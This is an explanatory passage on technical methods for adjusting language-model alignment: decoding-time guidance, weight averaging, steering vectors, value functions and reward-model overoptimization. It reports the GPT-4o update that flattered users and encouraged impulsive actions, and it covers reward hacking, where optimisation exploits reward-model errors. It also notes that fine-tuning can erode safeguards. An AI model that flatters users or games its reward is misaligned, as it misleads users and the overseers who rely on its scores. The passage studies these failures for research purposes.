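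A strength λ above 1 can improve on the trained model. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, DeRa with λ = 2 had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 28.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20.2 per cent for ordinary DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 36.5 and 25.2 per cent. The results for two smaller models are harder to trust because the paper gives identical AlpacaEval scores for DeRa on both.

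*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) in effect lets λ grow without limit, so that the ranking of tokens depends only on the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's. The method picks the token with the highest ratio among those to which the aligned model gives a reasonably high probability, since the ratio is unreliable for unlikely tokens. On four models and six datasets, a reward model scored the method's replies above the DPO model's ordinary replies in 60 to 99 per cent of comparisons.

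Once a developer has found a good strength, a short training run can remove the extra computation during decoding. *Flexible Realignment* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps to copy the mixed probabilities of its original version and a version trained to reason better. With λ = 2, the new model's solutions to mathematics problems were 42 per cent shorter than the original's, compared with 34 per cent shorter for the version trained to reason better, which had similar accuracy and had taken 3,800 GPU-hours to train.

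Reward-guided decoding has an adjustable strength from the start, because the guidance weight w corresponds to 1/β. A change to w takes effect immediately, but the result is only approximate, as with DeRa. The exact value of a prefix depends on β, so a model trained to score prefixes for one strength will be slightly wrong at others.

### Combining several preferences

Suppose the service has one model trained to be cautious and another trained to be friendly. Retraining on a weighted sum of the two rewards is the direct way to get both, but each new balance takes another run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the weights instead:

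θ_soup = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …,

where the shares a₁, a₂ and so on are positive and add up to one. All the models must start from the same base. The average then equals θ_base + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + …, where each Δ is an alignment vector. Soups are therefore a special case of MEAV's multi-domain edits, which also allow negative strengths and totals other than one. Shahriar and colleagues describe soups as typically producing a fixed blend, but Rame and colleagues choose the shares after training and vary them continuously.

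Two copies of LLaMA-7B were trained by PPO, one with a reward for the completeness of summaries and the other with a reward for their accuracy. Averaging the two models' weights in varying proportions, which produces models called soups, gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as retraining at many balances of the two rewards. The methods were compared by the area between their scores and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, soups scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340. On Reddit posts, soups were slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

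The alternative is to mix what the models predict. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, choose each token by combining the models' probabilities:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^a₁ · π₂(y|x)^a₂ · …

If each π_i is the best model for its own reward r_i, with the same base model and the same β, this product is proportional to π_ref · exp((a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …)/β). Retraining on the combined reward aims for the same distribution. As with DeRa, the result is exact only for whole replies, and every model has to run at each step.

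Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches using three versions of LLaMA2-7B, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These are the scores for the separate models and for equal mixtures of all three:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
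| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Mixed probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The paper's headline result, a 12.8 per cent improvement over averaging weights, is an increase from 0.39 to 0.44. As with the gain reported for ARGS, the percentage means little. Across ten sets of shares, mixing probabilities did better than averaging weights in seven and worse in three, with an average lead of about 0.06.

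The humour model alone has a higher average than either mixture, and in all ten cases the best of the three separate models beat both mixtures on the weighted total. One likely reason is that mixing models that have moved in different directions brings the result closer to the base model, which reduces both its reward and its KL penalty. A developer who needs some of each quality may still prefer a mixture, because none of the separate models offers the same balance, but one who only wants the highest total should check the separate models first.

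Later work doesn't settle whether averaging weights or mixing probabilities is better. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) compared adjustable methods on a task that balances helpfulness against safety. Averaging weights came second overall, ahead of mixing probabilities, but they ran the averaging method three times and the mixing method only once. They also found that using a person's preferences directly as shares could lose up to 24.7 per cent of the attainable score on a summarising task.

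Kong and colleagues' method, which came first, uses a small network to reset each preference's share of influence at every layer, based on the current activations. It can therefore give safety more influence on a risky question than on a harmless one. On a task combining helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, retraining a separate model for each balance of the three still scored higher.

### When averaging weights fails

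Averaging the weights of two models can work badly even when the models behave identically. Attention layers compare tokens using the product of two matrices, Q and K. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves as before. But averaging the original weights with the reversed ones sets both matrices to zero, which leaves the layer unable to compare tokens. Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of their models. The averaged model then did clearly worse than the one that mixed probabilities, although the two had performed about equally before.

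Models trained from the same start are unlikely to differ by a complete reversal, but averaging them can still weaken a learned effect more than intended. Suppose training raises a neuron's input and output weights from 0 to 1, so that together they contribute 1 × 1 = 1 to the output. Averaging equally with a model in which both weights stayed at 0 gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the effect instead of half. Shi and colleagues use a small network of this kind to prove that averaging cannot produce some combinations of preferences, whatever share each model is given.

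*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tested all pairs among 70 image-recognition models and found that merging helped when their weight changes pointed in similar directions, and that the benefit faded when they didn't. Merging can also work for one ability and not for another. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), a reward model averaged with its original version was better at judging preferences than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict, but worse at visual understanding.

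The more similar two models are, the safer it should be to average them. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained a family of models at six balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. To reach a balance in between, they either averaged the two neighbouring models' adapters or simply used the nearest trained model. They then measured how far the scores were from those of a model trained directly for that balance:

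| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest trained model | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging was closer overall, but it was far off on helpfulness when the target put 90 per cent of the emphasis on helpfulness. The experiment used only one training run per model. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly when the exact behaviour matters.

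Tsoi and Dönmez also point out that some preferences don't need an adjustable balance. In a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different replies in only 3 per cent of pairs, and training improved both at every balance they tried. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77 per cent of pairs and had to be traded against each other. The health service could count such disagreements in its own labels before paying for any training. This check was less reliable on data rated by GPT-4, where it predicted little conflict but the trained models wrote long, repetitive replies that lowered their scores.

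Reward-guided decoding can combine preferences without a separate language model for each, by adding up the scores of several reward models. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that adjusts how much each score counts, for each block of text, to favour whichever preference is doing worst. Generation was less than 4.5 per cent slower than with other controlled decoding methods. The method did better than counting all scores equally with up to ten preferences, but the worst score fell under both approaches as the number of preferences grew. MEAV had similar difficulty satisfying several preferences at once, reaching 22 of its 27 combinations with only three domains.

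### Moving a preference to another model

When the service replaces its chatbot with a newer model, what it can reuse depends on the form in which it stored the preference.

| What the service reuses | What the new model needs |
|---|---|
| Alignment vector | The same architecture and size, and closely related weights |
| Probabilities from another language model | The same vocabulary |
| Reward model that reads text | Nothing in particular |
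| Preference pairs | A new training run |

An alignment vector lists one change for every weight, so a vector from a 7-billion-parameter model can't be added to a 13-billion-parameter model. It can also fail on a separately trained model of the same size, because neurons in the same positions may do something different there. This is why MEAV's vectors carried over to a safety-trained version of the same Mistral model, whereas Zheng and colleagues' extrapolation failed between models that weren't trained from the same starting model.

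Working with probabilities avoids the problem, because two models with the same vocabulary assign probabilities to the same tokens whatever their size. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With shares of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45 per cent of a set of coding problems, compared with 42 per cent for the coding model alone. It also solved 44 per cent of school mathematics problems, up from 33. With equal shares, the coding score fell to 22 per cent, lower than any of the three models achieved separately.

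Liu and colleagues describe earlier methods, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, that transfer just the effect of training. They take a small model before and after training and add the difference to a larger model's predictions:

log π(v) = log π_large(v) + log π_small,aligned(v) − log π_small,base(v) + a constant.

If training tripled the small model's odds of writing "should" rather than "can", proxy-tuning triples the large model's odds as well. It adds the effect of training to a model's predictions, much as an alignment vector adds it to the weights, and it works across model sizes. In the tests that Liu and colleagues cite, proxy-tuning was competitive with ordinary fine-tuning of the large model, but the large model still has to run alongside two small ones.

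Reward models transfer most easily between language models if they take plain text as input. Best-of-N can use such a reward model with any language model, because the reward model's own tokenizer can process each finished reply. A reward model that scores every token in the vocabulary at once must share the language model's vocabulary, but it can be a different size. Xu and colleagues, for example, guided a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Controlled decoding needs a new value function for each base model.

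Preference pairs are also just text, so any later model can train on them. But they compare replies an older model wrote, and a much better model may never make the mistakes in the rejected replies.

### Undoing a change

Guidance is the easiest change to undo, because the operator only has to switch it off. To undo an edit, the operator can restore the stored base weights or subtract the vector. Restoring is safer, because adding and then subtracting a fraction of a vector can leave small rounding errors in weights stored at 16 bits. If somebody has fine-tuned the model since the edit, subtraction keeps the new training, which restoring the base weights would lose. But the model learned from that training with the edit in place, so it may not work as well once the edit is removed.

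Retraining has no such inverse, so the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything the model has learned since. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025. It reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 25 April, made the model noticeably more eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

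The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem in combination. The rollback couldn't undo them separately, so it removed the useful changes along with the harmful ones.

### Whether aligned behaviour lasts

Fine-tuning can also undo aligned behaviour unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it made Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to comply with harmful requests. A health service that fine-tunes its chatbot to book appointments should therefore test afterwards whether the chatbot is still cautious.

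The training method makes some difference to how long a change lasts. In experiments on GPT-2 medium, Sepahvand and colleagues found that further training on toxic examples undid less of REPO's improvement than of DPO's. They didn't compare retraining with weight edits.

Whoever holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, whichever method put them there.

Editing and guidance make it easier than retraining does to keep safeguards after later fine-tuning. The operator can add the alignment vector again if the weights have not moved too far, and changes to the chatbot's weights do not affect a separate reward model. Both methods still need new tests, because the old edit strength may no longer suit the new weights and the reward model can only choose among replies that the fine-tuned chatbot is likely to write.

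## Access to a reward model, its substitutes and its errors

A health service that rents a model over the internet can't edit or retrain the weights itself, because the company that made the model keeps them. The service's choice of method therefore depends partly on how much access it has to the model.

### Who can use which method

| Method | What the user needs from the language model |
|---|---|
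| Retraining and weight edits | The weights |
| Activation steering | The activations, and a way to change them |
| Token-by-token guidance | Next-token probabilities, and control over which token comes next |
| Best-of-N and prompting | Finished replies |

Token-by-token guidance doesn't need probabilities for the whole vocabulary. ARGS considers only the ten most likely tokens, so an interface that listed those tokens with their probabilities and accepted a partial reply would be enough. However, this would take one request per token, or 200 for a typical answer.

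The main commercial interfaces often don't offer even that for their reasoning models. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Developers who request log-probabilities from the GPT-5 series can expect an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them, according to a 2026 forum post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, has also listed the setting that raises or lowers chosen tokens' logits as unavailable for reasoning models.

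Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. But a developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects requests for log-probabilities.

A provider can also retrain a model for customers who never see its weights. OpenAI's guide to DPO fine-tuning describes training on a customer's preference pairs, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes training a reasoning model against a scoring program the customer supplies. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Best-of-N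 is still possible, because a customer can request several replies and score them with its own reward model.

Side effects also depend on the kind of access available. Si and colleagues found that prompting methods tended to reduce unsafe replies but could make models less truthful and increase bias and needless refusals. Methods that change activations did better on truthfulness and bias but often somewhat reduced general ability. Methods that adjust output probabilities produced modest gains with few side effects.

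### Whether an edit avoids the reward model

An edited model needs no reward model while it runs, but making the edit still requires a source of preference information. MEAV needs no reward model to make its vectors because it gets them from DPO runs, and an ordinary DPO model doesn't need one either.

Weight edits computed by formula need no training run, but they still need labeled data. ProFS needs pairs of contrasting texts, although flipped labels hardly affect it, and LLM-VA needs requests sorted into toxic and harmless.

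Choosing the strength of an edit also takes some measure of success, which for Zheng and colleagues was itself a reward model.

### One pair of models as a vector or as a reward

A developer who has an aligned model and its base model also has a kind of reward model. The derivation of DPO shows that the implicit reward of an optimally aligned model, β · log[π_aligned(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], differs from the original reward only by β · log Z(x), which is the same for every reply to a prompt. In the three-reply example with β = 1, adding log Z = 1.03 to the implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

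*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward. Substituting r = β · log(π_fine-tuned/π_ref) into π_ref · exp(r/β) gives π_fine-tuned, with the normalizing constant Z equal to one. This holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the fine-tuning was good. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned to give reckless advice defines a reward on which reckless replies score highly.

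The same two models therefore give the service either a change to the weights or a score for each token v after a prefix p:

Δ = θ_aligned − θ_base

score(v) = log π_aligned(v|x,p) − log π_base(v|x,p)

The score also deals with the problem of valuing unfinished replies. If the aligned model is exactly optimal, the score equals [V(x,pv) − V(x,p)]/β, where V is the exact value of a prefix. In the earlier example, "You can" had a value of 1.43 and "You should" had a value of 1. If the base model gives each a probability of one half, the value of "You" is 1.24, so "can" scores 0.19 and "should" scores −0.24. Real training only approximates the optimum, so real scores are approximate too.

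Mitchell and colleagues use such scores in emulated fine-tuning, which transfers the effect of training from a small pair of models to a large base model. In their example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model gives high probability only to places, but it doesn't single out the right city. The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than a wrong one, but it hasn't been trained to stick to the question. Combined, the models produce the right city.

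Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. Combining a small base model with a larger fine-tuned pair mostly improved helpfulness. Running a 7-billion-parameter pair alongside a 70-billion-parameter model adds about 20 per cent to the computation. Letting the small model draft several tokens for the full combination to check made generation up to 2.5 times faster.

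Alignment-aware decoding chooses the token with the highest score among those with at least a tenth of the probability of the aligned model's most likely token. Berdoz and colleagues justify this by showing that even an optimal model keeps some of the base model's tendencies. In the three-reply example with β = 5, the confident yes is still the most likely reply, at 0.43, although it has the lowest reward. The ratios of new to old probability are 0.86, 1.05 and 1.28, so ranking by ratio puts the pharmacist reply first. But the KL penalty was meant to preserve some of those tendencies, and only the one-tenth rule now stops the method from choosing implausible text.

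Forty people judged 502 pairs of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and preferred alignment-aware decoding to ordinary DPO output 58.7 per cent of the time. A reward model had scored it higher 72 per cent of the time for the same model and dataset. The method halves generation speed on one GPU and needs the model from before DPO. Results with PPO-trained models were mixed. When Berdoz and colleagues trained all the weights instead of LoRA matrices, the method's lead shrank, and on HH-RLHF a form of emulated fine-tuning scored higher.

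### Value functions on the activations

A developer can also use the reward model in advance and leave it out of the running system. RE-Control, from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, works as follows:

1. Score finished replies with a reward model and record the language model's activations h at every token.
2. Train a small network V to predict the final score from the activations.
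3. While the model writes, start with u = 0 and repeat u ← u + a · ∇V(h + u), where a is the step size. Each step moves the activations towards a higher predicted score.
4. Compute the next token's probabilities from h + u instead of h.

When V is a network with several layers, RE-Control can add a different vector at each token. If V were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so RE-Control would add the same vector at every token, as ordinary activation steering does.

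The preparation can require a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. A new base model also needs a new V because its activations will follow different patterns.

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) trains V on preference pairs as well as single scores. One added loss, −log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)), pushes the value of the preferred reply above that of the rejected one. Another, [V(generated) − V(preferred)]², keeps the value of the model's own reply close to that of the preferred reply. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 favoured each method's reply over the reply people preferred in the dataset.

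| Dataset and base model | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 53.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| SHP, Hermes-3-8B | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 73.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes-3-8B | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

Pref-CTRL's improvement over RE-Control is small here and depends heavily on the judge. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the first row's gain is 6.7 points instead of 0.2. Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, but DPO scored higher in every row with GPT-5.1 as the judge. On the last row's task, best-of-N scored 72.1 per cent and a form of activation steering scored 74.7, so the trained value function had no clear advantage over simpler methods.

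### A memory of scored text

The health service may have no reward model, only a few nurses with time to score drafts. *Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) presents ALEC, a method designed for a budget of 1,000 scores. If a nurse needs thirty seconds per draft, that is a little over eight hours' work.

ALEC stores pieces of scored replies in a memory, each as a list of numbers from a sentence encoder, together with a value based on the reply's final score. During generation, the language model proposes 15 continuations of up to 40 or 256 tokens. The value of each continuation s is a weighted average over the most similar entries in the memory:

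value(s) = Σ_j similarity(s, s_j) · value_j / Σ_j similarity(s, s_j).

ALEC uses the best continuation if it leads the second best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it uses the continuation with the highest probability under the language model.

In the tests, reward models supplied the 1,000 scores and also judged the results. These are average win rates over the unguided model on three tasks, with continuations of up to 256 tokens:

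| Base model | ALEC | ARGS | Controlled decoding | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 46% | 44% | 51% |

The other methods had to learn from the same 1,000 training samples, far fewer than they normally use. The results therefore favour ALEC when scores are scarce, but don't show how it would compare with ARGS using a good ready-made reward model. The difference was also smaller with a separate judge, Command-R+. In its harmlessness comparisons between ALEC and ARGS, 70 per cent of pairs were draws, and ALEC won 18 per cent and lost 12 per cent.

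### Activation steering from a hundred pairs

Activation steering needs neither a reward model nor gradient training. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, calculate the vector from 100 preference pairs. Their method, PaLRS, averages the activations for the preferred replies at one layer and token position, and subtracts the average for the rejected ones:

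v = mean(h_preferred) − mean(h_rejected).

PaLRS then scales v to the length of the average preferred activation and adds αv at the chosen layer for every token. Earlier methods also steered with preference data. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) lists several from 2024, including BiPO, which learns steering vectors from preference pairs.

The vector for mathematics raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school problems from 0.72 to 0.82, and Mistral-7B's from 0.45 to 0.53. PaLRS beat DPO on these problems in all five models tested, by an average of about 10 per cent of DPO's score. For a 3-billion-parameter model, finding the vector took 31 seconds, while DPO took 300.

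However, DPO had only the same 100 pairs, and it had barely changed GPT-2 when Uppaal and colleagues gave it 50. The comparison shows that steering gets more out of very little data, but it doesn't show that steering beats DPO trained on a normal dataset. PaLRS's two target tests, mathematics and programming, also have right answers, so they don't show whether a vector could make the health service's chatbot suitably cautious.

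The steering strength, α, must also be chosen carefully. La Cava and Tagarelli found that all the models were oversteered by α = 1, where the added vector is as long as a typical activation. Mistral and the smallest Llama model began to degrade at 0.4 to 0.6.

### Overoptimization

All these scores are imperfect measures of what people want, and pushing any of them too far can make replies worse. Suppose that the true quality of the chatbot's replies follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model measures it perfectly with one exception. One reply in a thousand repeats "please consult a professional" so often that it is useless. Its true quality is −3, but the reward model scores it at 6. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

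| N | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | −0.7 |

Searching more candidate replies finds better ones at first, but it also raises the chance of including a useless reply that the reward model scores highest, so the search selects it. The reward model's score keeps rising, so anyone who watches only that score will miss the decline in quality.

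Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised replies against the smaller ones. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the large model's score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

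The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models trained on more data were more robust to optimization. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The divergence of best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, so with a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality would peak at N ≈ 150.

The language models in that study are now old, but later work finds the same pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, as selection gets stronger, true quality unavoidably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that act during generation, including best-of-N. It proposes hedging, which means setting the strength of selection below the point where true quality starts to fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that the problem comes from replies unlike those the reward model has learned from, and treats such replies with pessimism. Cai and colleagues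 note that length is a common form of the problem, since reward models often favour longer replies.

Substitutes for a reward model can have the same problem. When Ashrafi and colleagues took more or larger steps than in their best setting, the reward model's average score fell, presumably because the activations were exploiting errors in V. Berdoz and colleagues used replies from alignment-aware decoding as the preferred examples in further DPO training. On one dataset, a first round starting from a tenth of the preference data nearly matched training on all of it, but a second round lowered the scores on two others.

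### Where the errors end up

Retraining builds the reward model's errors into the language model's weights, as may have happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. PPO searches for high scores only during training, so testers can examine the finished language model before anyone uses it. But correcting the reward model afterwards doesn't change the language model until it is retrained. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, though mistakes in its preference labels have a similar effect.

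Guided decoding repeats its search for a high score for every reply, including replies to questions no tester anticipated. But the operator can immediately replace a faulty reward model or reduce the guidance weight.

An alignment vector transfers everything its source model learned, including errors, and the edit strength λ scales all of it. Raising λ acts much like lowering the KL penalty, so it moves the model further along the overoptimization curve without using the preference data again. One model that Zheng and colleagues extrapolated gave much longer answers, which may be an example of this. A strength below 1 weakens both the errors and the intended change.
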